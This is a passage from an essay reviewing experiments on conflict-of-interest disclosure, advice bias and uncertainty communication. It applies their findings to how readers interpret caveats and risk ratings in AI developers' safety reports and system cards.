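Without disclosure, the advice was 20 points away from 38 on average, whether or not punishment was possible. Disclosure alone reduced this to 15, a difference that could be due to chance. With both disclosure and the threat of punishment, it fell to 10, and investors in that group guessed more accurately and earned the most. Only 15% of them had chosen to punish, so most of the effect seems to have come from the threat. Investors in every group still adjusted too little for the bias. Disclosure helped them because it made the advice better, the opposite of what happened with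 the coin jars.

The coin-jar experiments also left out reputation. In *Disclosing conflicts of interest*, Koch and Schmidt (2010) first reproduced the harmful effect of disclosure, then found that it shrank or even reversed as advisors gained experience and built reputations. But they also found that keeping the conflict secret could help reputations form. A plausible reason is that an advisor with a hidden conflict can pass for a neutral one only by giving accurate advice, and disclosure removes that incentive.

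Something like this may have happened in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2021). Recipients used star ratings from earlier rounds to choose between two advisors, then used the chosen advisor's estimates to choose between two jars of coins. An advisor earned 75 cents for each recipient who picked them, plus 50 cents if the recipient then took jar A. The experimenters used the same photographs for jar A and jar B, so they could check whether an advisor gave a jar a higher estimate when it carried the bonus.

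Without disclosure, advisors showed no bias toward jar A, so reputation seems to have been enough to keep them honest. With disclosure, they valued a jar 52 cents higher when it was jar A. That is a small bias on jars worth nearly $18, and the evidence for it weakens in the most demanding analysis (p = .099). Still, it is evidence against the idea that disclosure and reputation reinforce each other. Deck and Tracy note that most of an advisor's income came from being chosen, so a larger conflict of interest might have outweighed reputation even without disclosure.

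Professional norms also affect how advisors respond to having to disclose. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reduced bias where advisors saw the norm as putting clients first and increased it where they saw the norm as looking after themselves. On this account, having to disclose reminds advisors of what people in their position are supposed to do. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, explains that some of the participants were real advisors doing tasks close to their own work, so the result doesn't come only from students playing a role.

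In a 2017 experiment on financial advice, disclosure hurt the advisors and not their clients, and there was no sign of moral licensing or strategic exaggeration. Norms might also explain this null result, because the experiment's materials included a statement from Australian company law that resembles a promise to put clients first. But the experiment had only 54 advisors, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

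### Avoiding the conflict altogether

The most encouraging results come from advisors who could decline the conflict of interest. In their second experiment with the grid of dots, Sah and Loewenstein let advisors choose between earning $5 if the recipient's guess was accurate and $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. The share who chose the $10 option, which created the conflict, was 63% when the choice would stay secret and 33% when they had to disclose it. With disclosure, average advice fell from 62 dots too high to 8 too high, and the share of recipients who guessed within 10 dots of the right answer rose from 14% to 35%.

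This happened because fewer advisors had a conflict. Among those who kept one, disclosure made no significant difference to the advice. Sah and Loewenstein suspect that licensing is weaker for people who chose their conflict, since they can't tell themselves it was unavoidable.

A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisors, added a group that could decide whether to disclose. The share of advisors who accepted the conflict was 39% under secrecy, 16% under compulsory disclosure and about 24% under voluntary disclosure. In the voluntary group, every advisor who had refused the conflict said so, as the unravelling argument predicts, and 11 of the 20 who had accepted it disclosed it. Recipients earned about a dollar more each under either kind of disclosure than under secrecy. As in Jin and colleagues' experiment, however, recipients could see when an advisor had chosen not to disclose.

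An AI developer can't give up its interest in selling its own model, so avoiding the conflict is mostly an option for outside evaluators. They can refuse payment or insist on control of the final text. An evaluator can state that an agreement was unpaid, as METR did of its agreement with Anthropic, only if it chose that arrangement beforehand. Sah adds that advisors are more likely to decline a conflict of interest if they know in advance that they will have to disclose it. A rule requiring evaluators to publish their ties should therefore be in place before they sign a contract, when they can still avoid those ties.

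### The dispute over deniability

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the favourable experiments made dishonesty too easy to spot. Koch and Schmidt gave advisors a narrow range for the true value, and many advised values outside it. Feedback often exposed them as liars, so a later disclosure was especially damaging. In the coin-jar experiment, by contrast, the range ran from $10 to $30, and an advisor who suggested $26 for an $18 jar could have been bad at judging coins. Cain and Banker call this plausible deniability and consider it normal in real life. For example, a doctor who takes money from a drug company and prescribes its drug may sincerely believe in the drug.

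Cain and Banker make a similar objection to Church and Kuang's system of fines, which penalized every advisor whose advice was far enough off, provided that the investor had chosen to punish and lost the bet. Church and Kuang acknowledge that investors in real markets may struggle to prove that bad advice came from bias and not bad luck. Cain and Banker also say that in some of Sah's experiments, the medical advisors knew that another option was clearly better for the patient, while the financial advisors had room for honest doubt. When Sah removed the doubt from both settings, medical norms did reduce bias, but Cain and Banker take this to show only that such norms discourage deliberate lying.

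The reply is persuasive about Church and Kuang, and Deck and Tracy's result fits it well. Deck and Tracy used jars of coins so that advisors could always deny having skewed an estimate, and disclosure made the advice worse even though the advisors had reputations to protect. But the first experiment with the grid of dots complicates the argument. Those advisors knew the exact number, so any large overstatement was a lie, and disclosure still made them overstate more. The recipients couldn't check the number before they guessed, and they had no later round in which to respond. The effect of disclosure seems to depend more on whether the recipient can catch the advisor exaggerating than on whether the exaggeration is a lie.

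Cain and Banker also stress that real conflicts mostly produce unintentional bias. That is probably true, but the experiments on their side of the dispute provide little evidence about it. In the house-price study, advisors' private valuations were practically the same with and without a conflict, while their advice differed by tens of thousands of dollars, so they knew they were exaggerating. A developer's staff may instead have convinced themselves that their model is safe, in which case they would have no guilt for a disclosure to relieve. Disclosure might then leave their claim as biased as before.

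### What decides the direction

Together, the experiments suggest that disclosure is more likely to improve advice when recipients get informative feedback and when advisors are punished for bad advice, have a reputation to lose, follow a norm of serving the recipient, and can't easily deny having distorted the truth. These conditions depend on one another, and none is fully met for AI safety reports.

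**Feedback.** Recipients need to learn what the advisor must have known, and hearing the right answer afterwards may not teach them that. The house-price participants heard the true price of the previous house before each of the last two rounds. This did not measurably help them, although two rounds is very little practice. Readers of safety reports rarely get even that much feedback.

**Sanctions.** Punishing bad advice requires defining it. Church and Kuang could define it as advice more than 10 away from the true number. A regulator could similarly fine a developer for misreporting how many days a test lasted, but it would have trouble proving that a non-numerical risk rating was wrong.

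**Reputation** is the condition on which the experiments disagree most. Concern for their reputation restrained advisors when recipients could detect bad advice. It also restrained advisors with a hidden conflict, at least until disclosure revealed it. AI developers have a reputation to protect, since they publish system cards repeatedly and want customers to trust them. But they can't appear neutral, as an outside evaluator might.

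If Sah is right, the effect of a disclosure depends on how the people writing it see their job. A required caveat may lead a safety researcher to tone down the conclusion if they see the card as a scientific report, or to look for more confident wording if they see it as part of a product launch. These studies didn't test AI evaluators, so this is a guess based on how people in other professions behave.

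**Deniability** varies within a single report. Authors have little of it for facts that somebody could check, such as the number of tasks in a test, and a great deal for judgements, such as a rating of "low". If disclosure does tempt them to claim more, they have the most room to do so in the overall rating.

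## Experiments on people who are told their advisor has a conflict

Recipients in the coin-jar experiment did worse after disclosure partly because their advisors exaggerated more. Disclosure need not lead to more exaggeration in a safety report, for instance if an outsider checks the wording, but readers would still have to decide how far to discount the report's conclusions. Some experiments isolate that problem by comparing how people respond to the same advice with and without a disclosure.

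### Warnings about a misleading number

People's estimates tend to move towards any number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Cain and Moore tested whether the effect depends on what people are told about the number's source. As Cain describes the study, 112 students answered questions on topics such as the population of the United States, and accurate answers raised their chances of winning one of three $100 prizes. Before answering, they saw a suggested figure that was either 50% too high or 50% too low. The US population was then 281 million, so the suggested figures were 422 million and 141 million.

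Each student also received one of four warnings: that the suggestions came from someone trying to push their answers up, from someone trying to push them down, from a random process, or from someone who "may have been trying" to influence them one way or another. The researchers modelled the last warning on the vague boilerplate common in industry.

Students who saw high suggestions gave answers about 0.7 standard deviations higher than students who saw low ones, and which warning they received made no significant difference. The evidence is thin, because Cain gives the study a single paragraph and calls it an "unwritten experiment". Each of the eight combinations of suggestion and warning had only about 14 students, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The results suggest that a specific warning works no better than boilerplate, but they can't show that warnings do nothing,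 because every student received one.

Cain also describes a mock jury trial with a similar result. The plaintiff's lawyers suggested damages of $15 million to $50 million to some jurors and $50 million to $150 million to others. Jurors would know without a disclosure that a plaintiff wants a large award, and the judge had told them that the lawyers' recommendations were not evidence. The median award was still $15 million in the first group and $50 million in the second.

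Cain's explanation is that the size of a bias is extremely hard to estimate. A recipient would need to know how seriously the advisor takes professional norms, how tempting the reward is and how rewards distort judgement. Most people also expect bias to be deliberate, so someone who believes an advisor is honest may see nothing to correct. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) add in *The Limits of Transparency* that recipients who can't predict how a conflict will affect the advice may ignore the disclosure.

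Cain and colleagues found that showing recipients unbiased advice next to the biased advice can help, but Loewenstein and colleagues add that this worked only under nearly perfect conditions. Recipients had to get both opinions at the same time and know which advisor had the conflict, and the conflicted advice had to be clearly biased. A safety report could meet all of these conditions except the last, since a risk rating of "low" doesn't look biased.

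### When a disclosure sounds like a request

Some people fully understand their advisor's conflict of interest and follow the advice anyway. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments in which people chose between two lotteries, each decided by rolling a die. In the first, 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh took part in pairs, each with an advisor and a chooser. Lottery A had the better prizes, including a $20 Amazon voucher, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred it to lottery B. The advisor recommended one of the two on a form that listed every prize, so the chooser could see which was better. The chooser then picked a lottery while the advisor watched.

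Most advisors had a conflict of interest, because they got a prize draw of their own only if the chooser picked B. Some had to disclose this on the form, and others had to keep quiet about it. A large majority of both groups recommended B. When a conflicted advisor recommended B, 53% of choosers followed the advice if the conflict was hidden and 81% if it was disclosed.

Disclosure made these choosers more suspicious. Their agreement that the advisor had put their interests first fell from 3.35 to 2.86 on a five-point scale. But they also felt more pressure to help the advisor and more discomfort about refusing. The researchers call this the panhandler effect. Choosers hear "I gain if you choose B" as "please choose B", and many people find it hard to refuse a request in person.

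The pattern held when the researchers offered larger prizes and when each lottery included a mystery prize that only the advisor knew about. It was weaker when choosers made their decisions in private. The table shows the share of choosers who followed a conflicted advisor's recommendation to pick B.

| Version of the experiment | Conflict hidden | Advisor disclosed the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Original prizes | 53% | 81% |
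| Larger prizes | 36% | 82% |
| Mystery prize known only to the advisor | 64% | 87% |
| Choice made after the advisor had left | 15% | 59% |
| Choice made in front of the advisor, then revised in private | 28% | 50% |

In the last version, 88% of the choosers who saw a disclosure picked B while the advisor was watching, but many switched to A once the advisor had gone. The remaining gap between 28% and 50% could be due to chance, although 49 pairs may also have been too few to detect a real difference. The effect was still large when choosers decided in private from the start, possibly because the advisors would learn the result a few days later from whether they received a voucher.

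Who made the disclosure also mattered. When the choosers learned of the conflict from a note in the researchers' instructions, 52% followed the bad advice, compared with 84% when the advisor told them. The two groups trusted the advice about equally, so the note conveyed the warning with less pressure to comply. A further experiment varied whether the advisor knew about the note. Compliance was 92% when the advisor made the disclosure, 72% when the note made it and the advisor knew, and 47% when the note made it and the advisor didn't know. Choosers seem to have worried mainly about how a refusal would look to an advisor who knew they had been told of the conflict.

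### When refusing looks like an accusation

People find it easier to refuse a request for help from someone whose job is to put them first. Few patients feel they owe their doctor a referral fee. But if a doctor discloses a fee for referring a patient to a clinical trial, a patient who then declines the trial may seem to be calling the doctor corrupt. Without the disclosure, the doctor could have assumed that the patient was happy with their current drug. In *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2019), the same three researchers named this worry about seeming to accuse an advisor.

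In three of its four experiments, participants imagined being a patient and listened to a recording of a doctor recommending a treatment. When the doctor disclosed a conflict, they trusted the doctor less and worried more that refusing would signal distrust. But they were no more likely to say they would follow the advice. Disclosure made no significant difference in the first experiment and made them less likely to say so in the other two.

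The largest of these experiments had 785 participants, who rated how likely they were to follow the recommendation on a five-point scale. The average was 3.73 without disclosure, 3.14 when the doctor disclosed a payment and 2.89 when the receptionist handed over a notice about it beforehand. Telling participants that the law required the doctor to disclose made little difference. In the third experiment, the doctor stood to gain a publication instead of money, and participants responded much the same whether the doctor described the conflict as small or large. This is more evidence that people notice a conflict without working out how much it matters.

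Compliance rose only in the fourth experiment, on a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island. A man working for the researchers offered 253 passengers $5 to complete a short survey. They could then take the cash or swap it for a lottery ticket worth $4.72 on average. Only 8% chose the lottery when he gave no advice, and 20% did when he recommended it. When he mentioned before recommending it that he would get a small bonus if they chose it, 42% did, even though they trusted him less. To check whether a longer conversation would have the same effect, he also tried opening with a remark about the lottery's risk, and 17% chose the lottery.

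The ferry result is striking, but it comes from one man making a recommendation that cost people 28 cents on average. He knew which script he was using, so his manner might have varied with it. Disclosure raised the share of women who chose the lottery from 15% to 47%, but made no significant difference among men. The researchers suggest that people who only imagine refusing underestimate how uncomfortable it will be, which would explain why the recorded doctors had less influence. That is plausible for patients, but the recordings may be a better guide to how people respond to reports, because nobody is waiting for a reader's answer.

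### Disclosure as a sign of expertise

Disclosing a conflict can make people more willing to take advice. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, showed readers aged 18 to 24 a blog post about making small rooms look bigger, which recommended a website for finding apartments. Some readers also saw a bold notice that the website had paid the blogger to review it. The notice made them more likely to say they would share the post, click the link and take the blogger's advice. They seem to have inferred that a company would pay only someone who knew the subject.

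Fewer than half of the readers who saw the notice could recall it afterwards, so many of them probably hadn't thought about it much. The post was less persuasive when the researchers asked readers to write down their thoughts about the notice, but it was often still at least as persuasive as it was with no notice. Only the readers asked to write down their thoughts saw the blogger as more biased.

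A similar effect appears in a far more serious setting, the treatment of early prostate cancer, where surgeons and radiation specialists each tend to favour their own treatment. Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel (2016), in *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust*, examined more than 250 recorded consultations in which men received this diagnosis. Of the patients whose surgeon disclosed a bias towards surgery, 71% chose surgery, compared with 26% of the others. But doctors who disclosed their bias also recommended their own treatment more strongly, which may explain much of the gap.

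The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which about 450 men watched an actor play the surgeon. Of those who heard the surgeon admit the bias, 74% chose surgery, compared with 65% of those who didn't. The effect was much smaller than in the recorded consultations, but it was still the opposite of what a warning should do. The men who heard the admission were also more confident in the surgeon's expertise.

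An AI developer is in much the same position as the surgeon. Because it built the model, it knows the model better than any outsider does and has a stake in the conclusion. A reader who learns that the company's own staff ran most of the tests could take this as a reason for caution or as a sign that the testers knew what they were doing. Both inferences are partly right, which makes it harder to say how the reader should respond.

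### Doctors and peer reviewers

Expert readers might handle disclosures better because they can judge the evidence for themselves. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* describes a 2012 study of 269 American doctors by Kesselheim and colleagues. Each doctor read three short summaries of trials of invented drugs. The trials varied in rigour, and each summary listed the funder as a drug company or the National Institutes of Health (the US government's medical research agency), or listed no funder.

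The doctors recognised the more rigorous trials and had more confidence in them. They had less confidence in trials funded by a drug company and, according to NEJM Clinician, were less willing to prescribe a drug based on such a trial. Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that the doctors discounted industry-funded research "similarly for high-quality studies and low-quality studies".

That looks like too much discounting, at least for the best trials, because a rigorous design makes it harder for a sponsor to distort the result. The Incidental Economist partly defends it. A reader can't tell from a summary whether a company withheld data, hid an earlier failure or hired a ghostwriter, so some suspicion is rational however good the trial looks. How much is unclear, and the experiment can't settle it, because the drugs were invented and have no true effects to compare the doctors' judgements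 with.

Discounting advice too heavily can also do harm. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, object that much of the research on disclosure treats having a conflict as the same thing as giving biased advice. In the lottery experiments, ignoring the conflicted advisor was nearly always the right decision. But a doctor who dismisses a sound trial because of its funder may deny patients a useful drug, and a regulator who dismisses a sound evaluation because the developer ran it may restrict a safe model.

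Other experts hardly reacted to disclosure. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, gave each of 354 French general practitioners a summary of one of 75 real trials funded by drug companies. On a scale from 0 to 10, the doctors' average confidence in the conclusions was 3.6 with no disclosure, 3.8 when the summary named the funder and 3.2 when it also listed the authors' financial ties. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the study was only large enough to detect a big effect, and its results are compatible with disclosing both lowering confidence by as much as 1.3 points.

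*The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised study of Dutch psychiatrists, also found no link between disclosing industry funding and how credible they considered a trial. The paper calls this a striking contrast with the psychiatrists' attitudes towards the drug industry. They were more critical when the trial reported a positive result.

In a randomised trial by John and colleagues (2019), telling peer reviewers about authors' conflicts of interest did not change the reviewers' ratings. Of these studies, this is probably the one most similar to the case of an expert reading a safety report, because peer reviewers examine a long technical document as part of their work and write a judgement that has consequences. The reviewers may have felt able to assess the research directly, in which case leaving their ratings unchanged could have been reasonable. They may also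 have failed to allow for problems that a manuscript would not reveal, such as an analysis that the authors ran and left out.

The studies may disagree partly because they presented the material differently. Kesselheim's doctors each read three summaries with different funders, which made the funder hard to overlook, while the French doctors read only one. Readers may therefore be more likely to act on a disclosed conflict when they can compare summaries, though they won't necessarily discount by the right amount.

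### Reading a report with nobody watching

Most people who read a system card never meet the people who wrote it. Anthropic can't see whether a particular reader accepts its "low" rating, and it loses nothing noticeable if that reader doesn't. The panhandler effect and insinuation anxiety both depend on the advisor finding out about a refusal, or at least on the recipient imagining that, so they should be weak or absent here. We can therefore infer little about ordinary readers from the finding that disclosure makes people follow bad advice.

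The finding may be more relevant to officials and outside evaluators who deal with developers regularly. If a company openly acknowledges its commercial interest at a meeting and then explains why it considers its model safe, an official who still disagrees may worry about seeming to accuse the people in the room of dishonesty. An evaluator may also worry about losing access to the next model. The lottery experiments suggest two precautions: making the decision after the company's staff have left and having a third party describe the company's interests. Neither has much direct support in AI evaluation, since the participants in the experiments were strangers playing for vouchers and chocolate bars.

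The expertise effect probably also occurs with written disclosures, because the blog readers had no contact with the blogger. A long system card also encourages people to read quickly and absorb a disclosure without thinking about what it implies. Asking readers to stop and consider the disclosure would help, but few would do that with a 190-page document.

Readers of AI safety evaluations face the same difficulty in knowing how much to discount what they are told. Suppose a card implies that a model has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, and the reader knows that the developer would like this figure to be low. If developers typically understate risk by half, the reader should believe 2%, and if they understate it tenfold, 10%. A regulator who would step in at 5% can't tell which figure is closer to the truth just from being told that the company has a commercial interest.

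Readers of safety reports have a much shorter record to learn from than doctors, who have decades of industry-funded trials. A developer could help by publishing how its earlier assessments compared with what was later discovered. Anthropic did something like this when it disclosed the incident that its first scan had missed. Readers could learn more from that disclosure about how far to trust such a search than from a notice about Anthropic's commercial interests.

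## Experiments on caveats and statements of uncertainty

Most caveats in a system card concern weaknesses in the tests, not the company's motives. Readers of these caveats don't have to judge anyone's honesty, but they still have to work out how much weaker the evidence is than it looks. Most research on how people do this concerns official statistics and prescription drugs.

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, distinguish direct uncertainty, which concerns a number or claim itself, from indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the evidence behind it. The margin of error on a model's election-integrity score is direct uncertainty. METR's remark that it used only five tasks expresses indirect uncertainty, as do most caveats in AI safety reports. The largest experiments tested direct uncertainty, so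 they say more about how to word a margin of error than about how to admit that a test was poor.

### Ranges and vague statements

Experts often worry that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed, while others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000). A third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

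| Average rating (scale of 1 to 7) | Figure alone | With a range | With a vague statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number is | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range had no significant effect on either kind of trust. The vague statement lowered both, although it described the same uncertainty. For unemployment, that uncertainty was only about 5% in either direction, so a drop of a full point looks like an overreaction. People who read that a figure might be wrong, but not by how much, seem to have assumed the uncertainty was larger than it was.

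In the second experiment, the researchers halved and doubled the unemployment range, and replaced "somewhat" with "slightly" or "a lot". Neither change made a significant difference to how uncertain people thought the figure was, though the result was close to the threshold (p = .055). Someone with no particular use for the figure could reasonably treat an error of 2% and one of 10% alike. Treating "slightly" and "a lot" alike is harder to excuse, and a regulator judging how much a test is worth needs to tell them apart.

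Putting "estimated" or "around" in front of a number had no detectable effect, and people didn't think the number was any less certain than a bare figure. In the fourth experiment, on migration from the EU, people's views on immigration affected how much they trusted the figure but not how they responded to the uncertainty. This matters for AI because many readers also start with strong opinions about it.

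The field experiment used a live BBC article reporting that unemployment had unexpectedly risen from 3.8% to 3.9%. Among 1,531 readers, those who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" after the new figure rated it slightly more uncertain than those who saw no range (3.56 against 3.31). Trust in the figure and in the statisticians didn't differ significantly between the groups. The online experiments also found that a range does little damage to trust.

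The range included the earlier figure of 3.8%, so the rise reported in the story might not have happened. A well-calibrated reader would have become less sure of the rise. The researchers asked only about the figure and the people who produced it, so it is unclear whether the range helped anyone understand the news.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the disease needed hospital care. Some also saw a range of 10% to 34%, so the true risk could have been twice the estimate. The range raised the average rating of uncertainty by only 0.17 points on a seven-point scale, while a vague statement raised it by 0.38. In a second study,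 2,309 people in the UK read about current deaths or a forecast for the following week. Those who saw a forecast of 591 deaths a day with a range of 371 to 1,081 thought it no more uncertain than those who saw 591 alone.

Kerr and colleagues conclude that communicators can report ranges without losing much trust. This is more reassuring for a statistics office than for someone who wants readers to act on the uncertainty, since trust may survive partly because the range makes so little impression on readers. In an exploratory analysis of the migration experiment, statements of uncertainty seemed to lower trust only by making the number seem more uncertain, which fits this explanation.

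But readers did notice the ranges. Across the four online experiments, the vague statement raised perceived uncertainty about twice as much as a range did, and lowered trust in the number nearly four times as much. A range therefore conveyed some of the uncertainty with less loss of trust. For a developer reporting a benchmark score with a known margin of error, a range is the better choice.

### When admitting a limitation makes a claim more believable

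*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers a much wider set of experiments, with 68 experiments on 38,947 people from 48 publications. It groups them by the source of uncertainty described in the message.

Messages about disagreement among experts produced most of the negative effects, meaning that people believed the claim less, found it less credible or were less willing to follow it. These messages never produced a positive main effect. Stating uncertainty as a range or probability had positive effects or none. For admissions of a gap in knowledge, including a study's limitations, six publications found a positive effect and seven a negative one, with one publication in both groups. Few experiments tested the general reminder that scientific findings may change.

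Most caveats in AI safety reports are admissions of a gap, so the review gives little basis for predicting whether they will make readers more or less confident. The exception is open disagreement, such as when an outside evaluator disputes a developer's rating in the same document. Readers will then probably believe the rating less, whether or not the evaluator is right.

Gustafson and Rice used "positive" to describe persuasive effects, and left out experiments that measured whether people understood the message correctly. A caveat that made a weak claim more convincing would therefore count as positive. Something similar happened in a 2004 experiment by Corbett and Durfee, in which readers of a news story about global warming thought scientists were more certain when the story mentioned the study's limitations. In a 2008 experiment by Jensen, readers found scientists and journalists more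 trustworthy when reports on cancer research included caveats.

Rewarding candour is generally sensible, since people who admit limitations are probably more careful on average. But a reader who can't judge the tests can rely only on the tone, and could give a company with poor tests and a frank list of their faults as much credit as a company with good tests.

The effect of a message also often depended on the reader. Nan and Daily (2015) found that a message about scientific disagreement over vaccine safety made supporters of vaccines more supportive and opponents less so. There was no such split in the migration experiment, possibly because a numerical range leaves less room for interpretation than a dispute. A caveat without any indication of whether an evaluation overestimates or underestimates risk could similarly divide readers who already consider AI companies reckless from those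 who consider safety concerns overblown.

Many of the experiments were small, and Gustafson and Rice warn that some of the effects may not replicate. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure uncertainty. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) examined 58 studies and found 68 different measures, so two experiments that both report an effect on "uncertainty" may have measured different things.

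### Telling people what a limitation implies

Choices between drugs offer a better test, because experimenters can offer one drug with stronger evidence behind it than the other. Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, two physicians at Dartmouth, ran such a test in a national trial with 2,944 American adults, described in Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011). Each participant chose between two cholesterol drugs and between two heartburn drugs.

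One cholesterol drug reduced heart attacks, while the other had only been shown to lower cholesterol. Lower cholesterol is a surrogate outcome, an indirect measure that doctors hope will translate into better health. The two heartburn drugs were equally good as far as anyone knew, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved one that year and the other eight years earlier. Everyone saw these facts in the choices themselves.

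Some participants got no further information. A second group got a short explanation, which Schwartz and Woloshin reproduce in *Communicating uncertainty about benefits and harms of pharmaceutical products*. The explanation for the cholesterol drug with the weaker evidence included the sentence "It is not known whether it will help patients feel better or live longer." The one for the new heartburn drug warned that rare but serious side effects may emerge after more people have used a drug. A third group got an explanation and advice, such as to ask for a drug with a longer track record.

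| Share who chose the drug with less uncertainty | No explanation | Explanation | Explanation and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol drugs | 59% | 71% | 71% |
| Heartburn drugs | 34% | 53% | 53% |

The heartburn result is more instructive because the approval date, though accurate and relevant, led most people to the less thoroughly tested drug unless they were also told why a short track record is a disadvantage. Without that explanation, about two thirds chose the newer drug. Schwartz and Woloshin attribute this to a common belief that new means better.

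Technical caveats in a system card could mislead readers in the same way. An evaluator knows that ten business days and five tasks amount to a brief look, but a legislator may not know this and might take the same words as a sign of thorough outside testing.

The advice made no difference to participants' choices, which is useful for evaluators who don't want to tell a government what to do. The explanation still made a difference when participants imagined that their doctor had recommended the cholesterol drug with the weaker evidence. Of those who had read the explanation, 58% said they would ask for the other drug, compared with 49% of those who hadn't.

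But nearly half of the people who read the explanation still chose the new heartburn drug, and only 41% both chose the older drug and said it was safer, up from 26%. The choices were also hypothetical. More than a third of participants already believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and a quarter believed that it approves only drugs without serious side effects. A reader who assumes that no company would release a dangerous model might likewise take a caveat as a formality.

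A newer trial tested caveats on a more serious decision. In May 2025, Cherla, in *Communication of information about new cancer drugs*, asked 1,105 American adults to imagine being a 38-year-old woman with lung cancer. Two treatments had failed, and 10% of people in her situation live another five years. Participants saw a table of a new drug's benefits and risks and said whether they would take it. They then read one of five caveats and answered again.

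The share who would probably take the drug fell from 67.4% to 57.3%. The largest drop, from 67.9% to 53.3%, came from a caveat that the drug had only been shown to shrink tumours and that nobody knew whether it improved how patients feel or how long they live. A caveat about unknown long-term benefits and harms had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance. It makes sense to pay less attention to the long term for a patient with such a poor outlook, so participants may have weighed each caveat by how much it mattered to her.

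Two features of the trial make the 10-point drop hard to interpret. Everyone read a caveat between the two questions, so some people may have changed their answer because the researchers asked again. There was also no right answer, since a patient with few options may reasonably try a drug on weak evidence. Surprisingly, the share of people who were certain the drug would work well barely changed, from 37.1% to 34.5%. Perhaps people had been willing to try it as a long shot all along, and the caveat made that less attractive. A survey that asked only about confidence would have missed the effect on decisions.

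Schwartz and Woloshin also show that a neutrally worded caveat can omit the most important information. The FDA was concerned enough about the weight-loss drug Belviq to require a long-term trial, because similar drugs had left the market after damaging people's hearts. Yet Belviq's label stated only that its effect on cardiovascular illness and death "has not been established". A doctor reading that sentence could not tell that the FDA was worried about harm in particular, or that it had reason to be. A system card that reports "no indication" of a dangerous ability has the same weakness if its authors have a specific reason to think their search fell short.

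### The drug facts box

*The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) describes a more ambitious format, a one-page table showing how often each benefit and harm occurred with a drug and without it. Its example is Abilify, added to an antidepressant that hasn't worked well enough. The box shows that, compared with patients on a placebo, patients on Abilify improved 3 points more on a 60-point scale, and an extra 21% of them developed a severe inability to keep still. A magazine advertisement for the drug gave no figures for the benefit and listed this side effect among milder ones such as headache and nausea.

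In one study of 203 people, 97% could find the right percentage in the benefits section of a drug facts box. In a national trial of 231 people, 68% of those who saw advertisements with the boxes chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those who saw standard advertisements. The short explanations produced a much smaller gain.

But the layout may not be why fact boxes did better. *Risk communication in tables versus text* points out that most studies compared fact boxes with material that had different content. Schwartz and Woloshin found in earlier research that only 13% of magazine drug advertisements gave any data on benefits, so the box may have done better simply because it included the numbers. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* notes that a guideline on health information found only two small randomised trials comparing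 fact boxes with other formats and made no clear recommendation. Schwartz and Woloshin disclose that they cofounded and own shares in a company called Informulary.

For safety reports, the distinction between layout and content may not matter much, because a table would make authors produce numbers they now leave out and give them a place to record what they don't know. Schwartz and Woloshin drew up a box for Tysabri, a multiple sclerosis drug that the FDA approved after one year of a two-year trial. It shows that 76% of patients on the drug had no relapses in that year, compared with 53% on a placebo. The entry for change in disability is "Unknown". A paragraph about relapses could easily have left disability out without many readers noticing.

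*Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* suggests that empty cells like this one could even make a source more credible. A similar table for AI evaluations might have a row for each danger, with columns for the result, the length of the test and the evaluators' estimate of how often such a test would miss the danger. A busy reader would learn more from a row marked "not tested" than from a 190-page document that doesn't mention the danger.

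### What readers hear in "low" and "cannot rule out"

Safety reports often express their conclusions in words, and people attach quite different probabilities to words such as "likely". The best-known evidence concerns the reports of the UN climate panel, the IPCC, which defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90% and "very unlikely" as at most 10%.

In a study published in 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked members of the public in 24 countries what probabilities they thought the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change meant by its verbal phrases for likelihood. The answers were typically closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when people could look up the official definitions. Printing the numerical range next to each phrase brought the answers closer to the definitions and helped people tell the phrases apart. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information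 System* likewise concludes that adding numbers to verbal statements of probability makes people's interpretations more consistent.

The definition therefore needs to appear beside the phrase every time, not just in an appendix. Vague wording can work against the developer. Anthropic's rating of "low" has no number beside it, and if readers interpret it as closer to the middle of the scale, as they did with the climate reports, some will think the risk is higher than the company means.

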